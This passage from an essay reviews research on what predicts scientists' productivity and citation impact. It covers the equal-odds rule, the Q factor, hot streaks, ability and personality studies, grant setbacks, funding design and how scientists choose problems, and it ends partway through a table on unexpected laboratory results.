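*Non-cumulative measures of researcher citation impact* (2021) reports much better predictions without a cumulative measure. Citation impact averaged over years 3 to 5 of a career explained 74% of the variation in the same measure over years 6 to 8. But the sample combined winners of the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, the top honours in mathematics, with a group from the University of Massachusetts. Mixing two such different groups is the opposite of range restriction and makes prediction look easy, because knowing which group someone belongs to already helps a lot to predict their citation impact.

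Another way to avoid the problem is to predict something other than citations. Koltun and Hafner compared scientists' ranking by h-index with their ranking by awards five years later. The correlation was 0.32 for the 2004 h-index and 0.24 for the 2014 h-index. For a version of the h-index that divides citations among co-authors, the 2014 correlation was 0.33. So past work predicts later recognition, but only modestly.

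### The equal-odds rule

The quality of a scientist's next paper is hard to predict, perhaps because each work a scientist produces has about the same chance of being important. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed this as the equal-odds rule. Under this rule, someone who writes *N* papers, each with a chance *r* of becoming a hit, should expect *rN* hits. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. If *r* is 5%, that chance is 40% with ten papers and 87% with 40.

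The rule could hold within a scientist's career but not between scientists. A chemist's fortieth paper may be as likely to succeed as her fourth, while each of a colleague's papers is twice as likely to succeed as any of hers.

Some evidence suggests that the odds of a hit are also equal between scientists. Hönekopp and Kleber (2008), in *Sometimes the impact factor outshines the H index*, studied articles by editorial board members of the journal *Retrovirology*. An article's odds of becoming a hit appeared unrelated to its author's eminence. But everyone on an editorial board is already established, so the sample's narrow range of eminence could have hidden a real difference.

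Data on a whole country's scientists point the other way. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2010), in *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities*, examined 26,273 scientists at Italian universities. They assumed that a scientist's total citations are proportional to the number of papers raised to some power. Under equal odds that power would be 1, so twice the papers would go with twice the citations. They estimated it at 1.25, so twice the papers went with about 2.4 times the citations.

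Part of that excess may be an artefact of fitting the curve to logarithms. Suppose that every paper, whoever writes it, has an even chance of getting one citation or nine. Averaging the logarithms gives a typical total of 3 citations for authors with one paper and 7.7 for authors with two, which is more than double even though every paper has the same odds. This happens because a few papers get far more citations than the rest.

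One comparison in the same study largely avoids this problem because it scores each paper by the percentage of similar papers with fewer citations, so a huge hit counts for little more than an ordinary success. The most prolific tenth of scientists still ranked about 21 percentile points above their colleagues by average score, or 18 points when co-authors shared the credit for a paper. Prolific Italian scientists therefore wrote better-cited papers on average, and the idea that every scientist's papers have equal odds of success looks wrong.

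This doesn't mean that writing more papers makes them better, since skill, money or a good group could raise both quantity and quality. Abramo and colleagues mention that an incentive to publish more seems to have backfired in Australia, which funded universities partly by counting their papers. Between 1990 and 1998, output rose while its relative quality fell.

Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo's *Are the authors of highly-cited articles also the most productive ones?* (2014) looked at Italian papers among the 5% most cited in the world for their year and subject. The most productive 5% of Italian scientists contributed to 58% of these papers. Yet 18.5% of those scientists wrote none in five years, while 17.6% of the other scientists wrote at least one. The overlap between productive and highly cited scientists arises partly because the study's measure of productivity counts citations, so one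 very highly cited paper can lift its author into the top group.

### The Q factor

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested equal odds within and between careers. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and they measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

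Within a career, a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be at any position in the sequence. For someone with 50 papers, each has a 2% chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers because that is when they write the most papers. When the researchers shuffled the citations among each person's papers and left the dates alone, they got the same pattern.

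Between careers, the rule failed. The researchers simulated physicists who all drew their papers' citations from one common pool and differed only in how many papers they wrote. In the real data, people with one very highly cited paper tended to have well-cited papers in general, which the simulation could not reproduce. They therefore gave each scientist a constant multiplier, the Q factor:

$$c = Q\,p$$

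Here *c* is a paper's citations after ten years, *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, and *p* is a random draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone. The draw represents the luck of the project. In logarithms, this becomes:

$$\log c = \log Q + \log p$$

Over many papers, the luck averages out. The average of log *p* was 0.92 in the physics data, so

$$Q = e^{\,\text{average of } \log c \;-\; 0.92}$$

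Suppose Mia has a Q of 2, Leo has a Q of 6, and they have the same luck on five papers.

| Paper | Luck (*p*) | Mia's citations (*Q* = 2) | Leo's citations (*Q* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

The average logarithm of Mia's citations is 1.61. Subtracting 0.92 leaves 0.69, and *e* to that power is 2, which matches her Q. Her best paper did better than four of Leo's, so one paper from each of them would not be enough to tell who has the higher Q. If her third paper had received 400 citations instead of 40, her estimated Q would have risen to 3.2. If she had written 50 papers, the same luck with one of them would have raised it only to about 2.1.

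The gap between Leo and Mia is much wider for rare successes. With the spread of luck that Sinatra and colleagues estimated, each paper has a 1.6% chance of reaching 120 citations if Leo writes it and a 0.05% chance if Mia does. Over 100 papers, Leo has a 79% chance of writing at least one that reaches 120, and Mia has a 5% chance. Over 200 papers, their chances rise to 96% and 9%. Writing more papers helps both, but Mia would need to write thousands to match Leo's chances.

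In a similar example from Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, and a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect about 250. Doubling the number of papers raises the first figure by seven citations and the second by more than 50. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that extra output does little for a scientist with a low Q. But both physicists gain about a fifth, because Q multiplies good and bad luck by the same factor.

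Scientists with a higher Q also tend to publish more. By the model's estimates, a physicist with twice as many papers as a colleague typically has a Q about 20% higher. This fits the Italian evidence that prolific scientists write better-cited papers.

### How well does Q predict later work?

The best evidence that Q lasts comes from 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of each person's papers. For 95% of them, the two values differed by no more than they would if the papers were in random order. The halves share no papers, so the agreement can't come from counting the same papers twice, as it can with the h-index.

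Predictions for individuals were less accurate. The researchers estimated Q from each scientist's first 20 papers and used it to predict the scientist's h-index after 40 papers. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of scientists. If the model were exactly right and its errors followed a bell curve, that figure would be about 95%.

Q is also a poor guide to any single paper. The model's estimates imply that differences in Q account for only about 18% of the variation in citations between papers, on a logarithmic scale, and luck accounts for the rest. A scientist's past work can therefore give a fair idea of how well their next 50 papers will do on average, but very little idea of how the next one will do.

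*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the timing of a person's best work is also random in creative careers outside science, and that the Q model fitted those careers better than a model with no individual differences.

### Hot streaks

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that a scientist's good papers cluster, whereas a constant Q implies that they are scattered at random through a career. In the careers of 20,040 scientists, each of the three most cited papers was equally likely to be at any position, but the top two were 1.57 times as likely to be back to back as they would be by chance. The clustering disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each scientist's papers.

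To explain this, they let a scientist's typical impact rise for a while and then return to its former level. In terms of the Q model, Q temporarily increases. A streak can begin at any point in the career, which is why the best paper still seems to come at a random time. When the researchers fitted this model to real careers, they found that:

- 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, and 68% of those had only one
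- a streak typically lasted 3.7 years, and the median streak took up about a fifth of the career
- scientists published no more papers during a streak than at other times

So in these careers, the best periods were not the busiest ones.

The evidence for clustering is stronger than the evidence for the 90% figure. Clusters are more common in real careers than in shuffled ones, but a model fitted to a noisy career may sometimes identify a high-impact stretch that is only luck. The effect is also modest. In a career of 50 papers, the two best would be neighbours 4% of the time by chance, and a factor of 1.57 raises that to about 6%. An effect this small may be why Sinatra and colleagues saw no general rise in citations around a physicist's best paper.

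A streak could also consist of several papers on one good idea, or a famous paper could draw readers to its author's later ones. If fame alone explained streaks, the most cited paper should usually come before the second most cited. Liu and colleagues found both orders about equally common. This counts against the simplest version of the fame explanation, although a famous paper can also send readers back to its author's earlier work.

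### Does Q measure ability?

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge, but they estimate it entirely from citations. If people cite a paper because they know its author's name, the author's Q goes up even if the paper is no better than anyone else's. A high and stable Q could therefore reflect reputation rather than ability.

Sinatra and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that physicists' papers were no better cited after their biggest success than before it. Fame from a single hit therefore doesn't seem to raise citations to later work much. The finding can't rule out advantages present from the start, such as a well-known supervisor or a crowded field in which every paper gets more citations. They acknowledge that the equations would be the same if Q reflected other factors, and that they don't know how Q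 depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community. Leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to Q, but that doesn't test the effect of working in a strong group for a whole career.

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further and questions whether Q needs to involve the scientist's ability. It cites research on misprints in reference lists, which suggests that people copy about 80% of citations from other papers' lists. Copying helps papers that already have citations, so some papers can become famous by chance. The original copying model couldn't explain why some scientists consistently write highly cited papers, but an upgraded version could. Fitting the same data without ability doesn't prove that ability is irrelevant, but it makes a good fit weak evidence for ability. Ratings by experts who didn't know who wrote each paper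 would be a better test.

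## Are productive scientists more able, more driven or more persistent?

Psychologists and economists have tried to separate scientists' ability from their reputation, money and colleagues by testing scientists, or testing teenagers and following their careers. The evidence is strongest for ability. Productive scientists also work longer hours, but it is less clear that the extra hours explain their output. The best-known finding on persistence, that an early failure makes scientists better, has not held up well.

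### Ability

In the late 1940s, the psychologist Anne Roe interviewed and tested 64 American scientists whom their peers had rated as eminent, and she described them in *The Making of a Scientist* (1953). Ordinary intelligence tests were too easy for these men, so she used a harder one. Converted roughly into IQ, where the population average is 100, their median scores were 166 for verbal ability, 137 for spatial and 154 for mathematical. The mathematical figure leaves out the physicists, who found even the harder test too easy.

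In the interviews, Roe was struck by how absorbed these scientists were in their work. Many worked nights and weekends and wanted to do little else. A common turning point was a student project in which they discovered they could find things out for themselves. But she did not interview a matching group of less successful scientists, who may have been just as absorbed.

The lowest verbal score in Roe's group was only about 121. Scores like that encouraged a popular claim that above an IQ of about 120, more intelligence makes no difference. People who make this claim also often cite Lewis Terman's study of about 1,500 gifted Californian children, which began in 1921. None of the children in the study won a Nobel Prize, but two whom Terman's testers had turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

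The future Nobel Prize winners whom Terman's study rejected are weaker evidence against IQ as a predictor than they seem, because far more children score just below a high cutoff than above it. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16, about 16 children score between 120 and 140 for each one who scores above 140. Even if children above 140 were five times as likely to win a Nobel Prize, the lower group would still produce about three times as many winners.

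Range restriction also makes the threshold claim look truer than it is. Suppose that ability and output have a correlation of *r* in the whole population. A study then covers only people above some cutoff, whose ability varies *u* times as much as the population's. The correlation within the study is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Among people with IQs above 130, the standard deviation of IQ is about 0.34 times that of the whole population (*u* = 0.34). This narrower range reduces a population correlation of 0.40 between IQ and output to 0.15, even though each extra IQ point adds as much output above 130 as below it. A correlation of 0.15 is too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 64 scientists.

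A fair test of the threshold claim needs many very able people and a test hard enough to separate them. IQs in the top 1% range from about 135 to over 200, but children in this range all get nearly everything right on most school tests, so their scores barely differ. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided this problem by giving its 12-year-olds the SAT.

Gregory Park and the study's directors, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, followed 1,586 of these children for more than 25 years. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) reports that, among participants whose highest degrees were at the same level, those with higher childhood mathematics scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This comparison may understate the effect of ability because of selection, as with GRE scores among admitted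 students.

In a related study of 2,409 participants, Park, Lubinski and Benbow found that the total score predicted creative achievement in general, while the balance between mathematical and verbal scores predicted its field. Participants who were relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to earn patents and hold scientific posts, and those who were relatively stronger verbally were more likely to write novels and hold posts in the humanities.

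Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, also count against a threshold. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Contestants solve six problems for up to 42 points, and the average score was 16. Comparing people from the same country and year, each extra point went with:

- a one percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics
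- 2.6% more mathematics papers
- 4.3% more citations

A contestant who scored one standard deviation (11 points) higher than another could therefore expect about a third more papers and 60% more citations, even though nearly everyone in this sample was already among their country's best young mathematicians. Points on the two hardest problems were also more predictive than points on the other four, which is the opposite of what we would see if ability stopped mattering above some threshold.

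This relationship exists partly because high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics. But among those who did, gold medallists published more and were cited more than silver and bronze medallists, who in turn did better on both measures than graduates of the ten top-ranked departments. Gold medallists with doctorates were also 50 times as likely as those graduates to win a Fields Medal, though this figure is uncertain because fewer than a dozen contestants in the sample won one.

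High scores might also help a career by creating opportunities. Agarwal and Gaule tested part of this explanation by comparing contestants just above and just below the cutoff for a medal, or for a better one. They found no detectable difference in later doctorates, papers or citations, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a 10% difference in papers.

An Olympiad score measures training as well as natural talent. Score, country and year of competition together account for only about 14% of the variation in how many papers contestants later produced. Ability alone was not enough, since contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Weaker universities or better-paid work outside mathematics could explain this gap.

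Mathematics may also reward quick problem-solving more than other sciences do. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extend the idea to the other science Olympiads and call these competitions "a powerful signal" of scientific talent.

### Personality

The standard source on scientists' personalities is Gregory Feist's *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (1998), which pools the results of many earlier studies. Those studies used different questionnaires, so Feist first sorted their scales into five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. He then compared scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists.

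He measured each difference with Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the trait. Scientists differed most from non-scientists in conscientiousness, meaning they were more careful and self-controlled. The average scientist scored about half a standard deviation above the average non-scientist, which is higher than about 69% of non-scientists.

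Creative scientists differed most clearly from their colleagues in openness and in the confident, dominant side of extraversion, each with a *d* of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Differences of that size are real but not much use for picking individuals. If a creative scientist and a less creative one were chosen at random, the creative one would be more open about 60% of the time.

So a trait that helps people become scientists doesn't necessarily help them become good ones. Range restriction may contribute to this pattern if training weeds out careless people, because the remaining scientists would differ less in how careful they are. The finding on confidence is also hard to interpret, because success makes people confident.

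The link with conscientiousness may depend on how researchers measure the trait. Margaret Kern, Paul McCarthy and colleagues (2019) used software to infer personality from the tweets of nearly 130,000 people in more than 3,500 occupations. The scientists in their sample were high in openness, as expected, but low in conscientiousness. People may tweet less carefully than they work, so the older questionnaires probably measure conscientiousness better.

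### Hours and motivation

The mathematician Richard Hamming argued for long hours in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He compared knowledge and productivity to compound interest, and said that someone who works 10% more than an equally able colleague will produce more than twice as much.

For the harder worker to end up producing twice as much, the colleague's yearly output would have to grow about a thousandfold over a career. Suppose it grows by a factor of *W*, and 10% more work means 10% faster compounding. The harder worker's output then grows by a factor of *W*¹·¹, which is twice as much only if *W*⁰·¹ is 2, so *W* must be 1,024. Real scientists' average output rises early and then slowly declines, so Hamming's figure is much too high.

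However, productive academics do work longer hours. In *The European research elite*, the most productive tenth of academics worked an average of 6.2 hours a week more than other academics who did research. The gap ranged from 2.2 hours in Italy to 10.2 in Germany.

Some of that extra time went into administration. Top producers spent significantly more time on it in seven of the 11 countries, and in six they were more likely to be professors, so some of their long hours may come with seniority. After adjustment for rank, collaboration and other factors, research hours predicted top status only in Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, where ten more hours of research a week went with 29% to 44% higher odds of being a top producer.

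The adjustment could hide part of a real effect, since long hours may help some people win promotion and build collaborations. People whose research is going well may also choose to spend more time on it. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The results for motivation are similar. No more than 2% of top producers in any country said their interests lay primarily in teaching. But after the same adjustment, a strong preference for research predicted being a top producer only in Ireland and Poland. An interest in research seems almost necessary for being a top producer, but many less productive academics have it too.

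### Returning after failure

Persistence can also mean coming back after a rejection. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which averaged $1.3 million over five years. They compared 623 applicants who scored just below the funding cutoff with 561 who scored just above it. The two groups were similar on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including earlier papers, citations and the standing of the applicant's institution.

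Among those who stayed in the NIH system, near misses and narrow winners published about as many papers as each other over the next ten years. But the near misses' papers had more impact:

| Measure | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the top 5% by citations, years 1–5 | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Average citations per paper, years 1–5 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Average citations per paper, years 6–10 | 32.3 | 28.8 |

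A near miss also raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. If weaker scientists were the ones who gave up, survivorship bias could explain the difference in impact.

Wang and colleagues tested for this problem. They compared the earlier records of the near misses and narrow winners who stayed, and found no difference. They then removed narrow winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. This raised the winners' average, but the near misses still did better. They concluded that failure itself had probably improved those who persevered. They also tested whether new topics, better collaborators or moves between institutions explained the gap, but none did.

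A toy example shows how the removal procedure can fail. There are ten near misses and ten narrow winners, and in each group the scientists would write 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 highly cited papers, whether or not they won a grant. The four weakest near misses quit, which leaves an average of 7.5. The two winners who would have written 4 and 7 papers leave for personal reasons. Removing the two weakest remaining winners makes the groups equal in size and raises the winners' average from 5.5 to 6.8. The near misses still have the higher average, even though rejection made none of them more productive.

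This seems to be what happened in a much larger replication led by Vincent Traag of Leiden University. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Near the cutoff, rejected applicants who later applied again had better-cited papers in the years between applications. But when the researchers also included people who didn't reapply, the later papers of rejected and funded applicants were cited about equally.

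RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary from the institute behind the replication, gives a likely reason. Rejected scientists are more likely to apply again if their research has gone well since. Wang and colleagues checked scientists' records from before the rejection, which would not reveal this kind of selection.

The replication has its own weaknesses. Most of the funders had no sharp cutoff, and the researchers had only average citation figures for each person. The original result also held when Wang and colleagues counted everyone who kept publishing, rather than only those who kept applying to the NIH. But one of the replication's reviewers noted that the setback effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. The effect also disappeared when the researchers looked at people who reapplied after ten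 years instead of five. Selection is therefore the more likely explanation, though the NIH applicants may have been an exception.

The Dutch grant study found that narrow winners later collected far more research money than narrow losers. This result and the NIH study's can both be true, because one early rejection can reduce a group's later funding while leaving its remaining members with a better average record. The Dutch study included people who had stopped applying, whereas the NIH study measured citations among people who had stayed.

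Like the Dutch study, the replication found that losers applied again less often. It estimated that an average applicant who won the first grant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for one who lost. Reviewers did not clearly favour earlier winners, so much of the losers' disadvantage came from not applying. Applying again after a rejection is therefore valuable even if the applicant learned nothing from it.

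Scientists still need to persist after winning their first major grant. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who had received their first major grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had failed to win another.

### Tolerance of early failure

Funders can make persistence easier by not punishing early failures. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, typically supports biologists for five years and usually renews that support at least once. It funds people rather than projects, so scientists can change direction. Its first review is lenient, and scientists whose support isn't renewed get two more years of money. NIH grants usually last three to five years, pay for a specified project and are harder to renew after poor results.

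Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended mainly on NIH grants. The institute had not chosen people at random, so the researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled its appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed. By their estimates, an appointment raised a scientist's output by:

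- 39% for all papers
- 55% for papers in the top 5% by citations
- 97% for papers in the top 1%

The gap in output appeared only after four or five years, so a three-year review would have missed it. Appointees also moved further from their earlier topics.

Appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This seems to be mainly because they published 39% more papers overall, which would lead to about 39% more failures even if the risk per paper stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different methods. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra failures as a sign of riskier research, but the much larger rise in top papers is better evidence that the work itself changed.

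Tolerance of failure may not have caused that change. The institute also gave its scientists a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees. Its judges may also have recognised people who were about to try something bold. In Akst's *Q&A*, an interview for *The Scientist* magazine, Azoulay said the data could not separate the effect of incentives from that of extra resources. He wanted funders to run proper experiments with different kinds of grant.

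### When to stop

The geneticist Mario Capecchi is a famous example of a scientist who stayed with one problem. Azoulay and colleagues recount that in 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Four years later, when his method was working, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

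Capecchi called it a big gamble and said that failure would have ended his NIH funding. Scientists who ignored similar advice and failed rarely get to describe what happened. Abandoned projects seldom produce a published paper, so career records can't show how often persistence was a mistake.

Laboratory experiments show that people often persist too long. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to split a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had earlier chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who believed someone else had chosen it gave it about $9 million.

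Determination can make people more likely to persist with a failing task. Gale Lucas and colleagues, in *When the Going Gets Tough* (2015), used a questionnaire to measure people's grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals. In one experiment, grittier people attempted fewer word puzzles in a set that included some unsolvable ones. In another, they were slower to give up a losing task, even when continuing cost them money. Neither experiment involved working scientists, but a scientist with a failing project faces the same temptation to continue.

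A simple model shows what is at stake. A scientist has a large supply of similar projects, and each takes two months to set up. Half are impossible, but she can't tell which. Each month of work on a feasible project has a 20% chance of success. If she gives up after *n* months without success, her average number of successes per month is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-0.8^n)}{2 + 0.5\,n + 2.5\,(1-0.8^n)}$$

The top line is the chance that a project succeeds before she gives up. The bottom line is the average time she spends on it, including set-up.

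| Months of work before giving up | Chance that the project is feasible at that point | Successes in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 25% | 6.5 |
| 12 | 6% | 5.4 |
| 24 | 0.5% | 3.6 |

A scientist does best if she gives up on a project after five months without success. If she gives up after one month, she spends most of her time setting up new projects. If she holds on for two years, she does even worse, because she spends so long on impossible projects. Even with the five-month limit, she will sometimes drop a project that would have worked.

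Better feedback helps scientists recognise impossible projects sooner. Azoulay and colleagues make this point about the Howard Hughes programme, which gives its scientists detailed criticism as well as time. The best time limit for a project also depends on how long it takes to set up another. If each new project took six months to set up instead of two, the scientist should work on a failing one for eight months before giving up. The time and money she has already spent on it should not affect her decision.

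## How do productive scientists choose their problems?

Most advice on how to choose research problems comes from successful scientists looking back on their careers, and only a few researchers have measured which problems scientists choose.

### What successful scientists say

In his 1986 talk, Hamming told scientists to work on important problems. He recalled asking chemists over lunch at Bell Laboratories what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He didn't count time travel or antigravity as important, however large the consequences, because nobody had a way to attack them. He said great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one.

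The biologist Uri Alon turns similar advice into a diagram. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, rates each problem on feasibility, such as how long it should take, and on interest, meaning how much it should add to knowledge. A scientist can then discard any problem that is worse than another on both counts. The problems that remain form what economists call a Pareto front. Here is a hypothetical set of five projects:

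| Project | Expected months | Interest (0 to 10) | Worse on both counts than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | none |
| B | 12 | 6 | none |
| C | 18 | 4 | B |
| D | 48 | 10 | none |
| E | 60 | 5 | B and D |

Only A, B and D are worth considering, and the choice among them depends on the scientist's career stage. Alon would give an easy problem like A to a new student, who needs an early success. B would suit a postdoc with little time. D is a grand challenge and would suit someone starting a laboratory, who can divide it into smaller projects.

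Alon also forbids new members of his laboratory to commit to a problem in their first three months. This lengthens a three-year project by about 8%, so the delay is worthwhile if it leads to a problem more than 8% better than the first one that came to mind.

Hamming and Alon disagree about who should judge whether a problem is interesting. Hamming asked what mattered to the field, while Alon tells scientists to ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth. Alon thinks personal interest keeps people motivated and leads to better science, but he offers no data for this.

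The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman collected testimony more systematically. For *Scientific Elite*, her book on American Nobel laureates, she interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Laureates said they had learned from their teachers what counts as a good problem.

This testimony can help researchers decide what to measure, but it is weak evidence that good choices caused the laureates' success. Zuckerman compared their publications with those of a matched sample of scientists, but the interviews were with laureates. Less successful scientists may have learned the same lessons from their own teachers. Eminent teachers can also pick the most promising students, who might have done well anyway.

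Scientists also forget how they reached their results. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded a laboratory meeting at which a group of biologists made a discovery. In *How scientists think*, he describes asking the researcher who had run the experiments how the discovery came about, a week later and again after one, three and nine months. The researcher never mentioned that his colleagues had done part of the reasoning. *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning In Scientific Laboratories* (Dunbar, 1997) reports that scientists had forgotten key steps after only two days. A laureate's memory of choosing a problem decades ago is probably no more reliable.

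### Traditional and innovative strategies

Published papers provide a record of scientists' choices that doesn't depend on memory. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015) uses 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to map what scientists knew about chemicals each year. Each chemical is a point on the map, and a link joins two chemicals from the year after they first appear together in a paper. By 2008 the map had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links.

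An algorithm then divided the map into clusters of chemicals that often appear together, which roughly correspond to subfields. The researchers sorted every link in a new paper into one of five strategies:

- **Jump:** the link involves a chemical that is new to the map.
- **New consolidation:** it joins two known chemicals in the same cluster for the first time.
- **New bridge:** it joins two known chemicals in different clusters for the first time.
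- **Repeat consolidation:** it repeats a known link within a cluster.
- **Repeat bridge:** it repeats a known link between clusters.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% were jumps. These shares barely changed, although the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22:1 in 1983 to 188:1 in 2008. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists are increasingly focused on established knowledge. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, and most pairs are probably not worth studying, so it's unclear how much scientists' choices should have changed.

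Other studies had similar findings. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) found that scientists working on baker's yeast tended to study important subjects earlier, but also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists connect only a small share of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and connect facts faster when they started out close together in the citation network.

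Innovative papers got more citations on average. Papers with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations in their first three years, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link between known chemicals and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. Citations also varied more for the rarer strategies, so innovative papers were riskier even after publication.

These averages leave out projects that failed and never produced a paper. The expected number of citations from a project is

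$$E = p \times \bar{c}$$

where *p* is the chance that the project leads to a paper and *c̄* is the average number of citations such papers receive. A new link is as good a bet as a repeat if

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{repeat}}} = \frac{8.38}{11.00} = 0.76$$

For a jump, the ratio is 0.65. If 90% of repeat projects lead to a paper, a project on a new link needs a 69% chance of leading to one, and a jump needs a 58% chance. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower, so a scientist who wants the most citations should usually stick to known links.

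That conclusion depends on a guess about how often projects fail, because their data contain no failed projects. The conclusion would be stronger if innovative projects also took longer. A jump that took one and a half times as long as a repeat would need almost the same chance of success to earn as many citations a year. On the other hand, a three-year citation count misses any later recognition.

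Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists attempt innovation, despite its low expected reward, because they are gambling on extraordinary recognition. They examined 241,176 papers by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry, all published in the 30 years before each prize. Jumps and new consolidations made up a larger share of these papers than of papers in general. The difference was small in percentage points but large relative to how rare these strategies are.

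This doesn't measure how much innovation raises a scientist's chance of a prize, because that would require following everyone who tried something new, including those who failed. Prizewinners may also have had better laboratories, which would make risky projects more likely to succeed. Foster and colleagues say they can't tell whether top scientists take more risks, see further ahead or are luckier.

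### What would be best for the field

The best choice of problem for a scientist's career may be a poor one for the field. *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Discovery* (2015) modelled science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a hidden network of molecules, with each experiment testing whether two molecules are linked. It compared the rule that biomedical scientists seemed to follow when choosing which pair to test next with rules that would uncover the network in fewer experiments. Scientists mostly explored around well-known molecules. Taking more risks and repeating less would have uncovered the network faster, especially in mature fields.

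A toy example shows why individual incentives can conflict with what is best for the field. Suppose ten laboratories can each run one experiment. If they all test the same promising link, each has a 90% chance of a publishable result, but the field learns about only one link. If each tests a different long shot with a 30% chance of success, on average the field discovers three links and seven laboratories have nothing to publish. Any laboratory could triple its chance of a paper by switching to the promising link. And if the failures stay unpublished, other laboratories may waste time repeating them.

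Sharing the rewards would change this, because if the ten laboratories shared credit for every discovery, they would have a 97% chance of at least one success from the long shots. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Evans suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Laboratories once did, or funding people instead of projects so they can spread risk across several projects. The Howard Hughes programme already funds people this way.

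The network model counts a fact as known once someone finds it, but first reports are sometimes wrong, so some repetition is useful. A field also doesn't need everyone to take risks. In the simulations of *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, communities dominated by mavericks found the true model fastest, but communities with equal numbers of each type of scientist also had enough mavericks to do well. The mavericks succeeded partly because the simulations allowed only them to move freely between candidate models.

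Simple rules for choosing experiments may also help. In the simulations in *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*, using a simple rule took much less work than choosing at random. But real scientists don't choose at random, so their savings could be smaller.

### What scientists do with unexpected results

Scientists also choose problems in the middle of a project, when a result surprises them. Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, recording their weekly meetings. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings from three such laboratories and counted what happened to each result:

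| Results | Number |
|---|---|
| All results | 417 |
| Results that contradicted the scientists' predictions | 223 |
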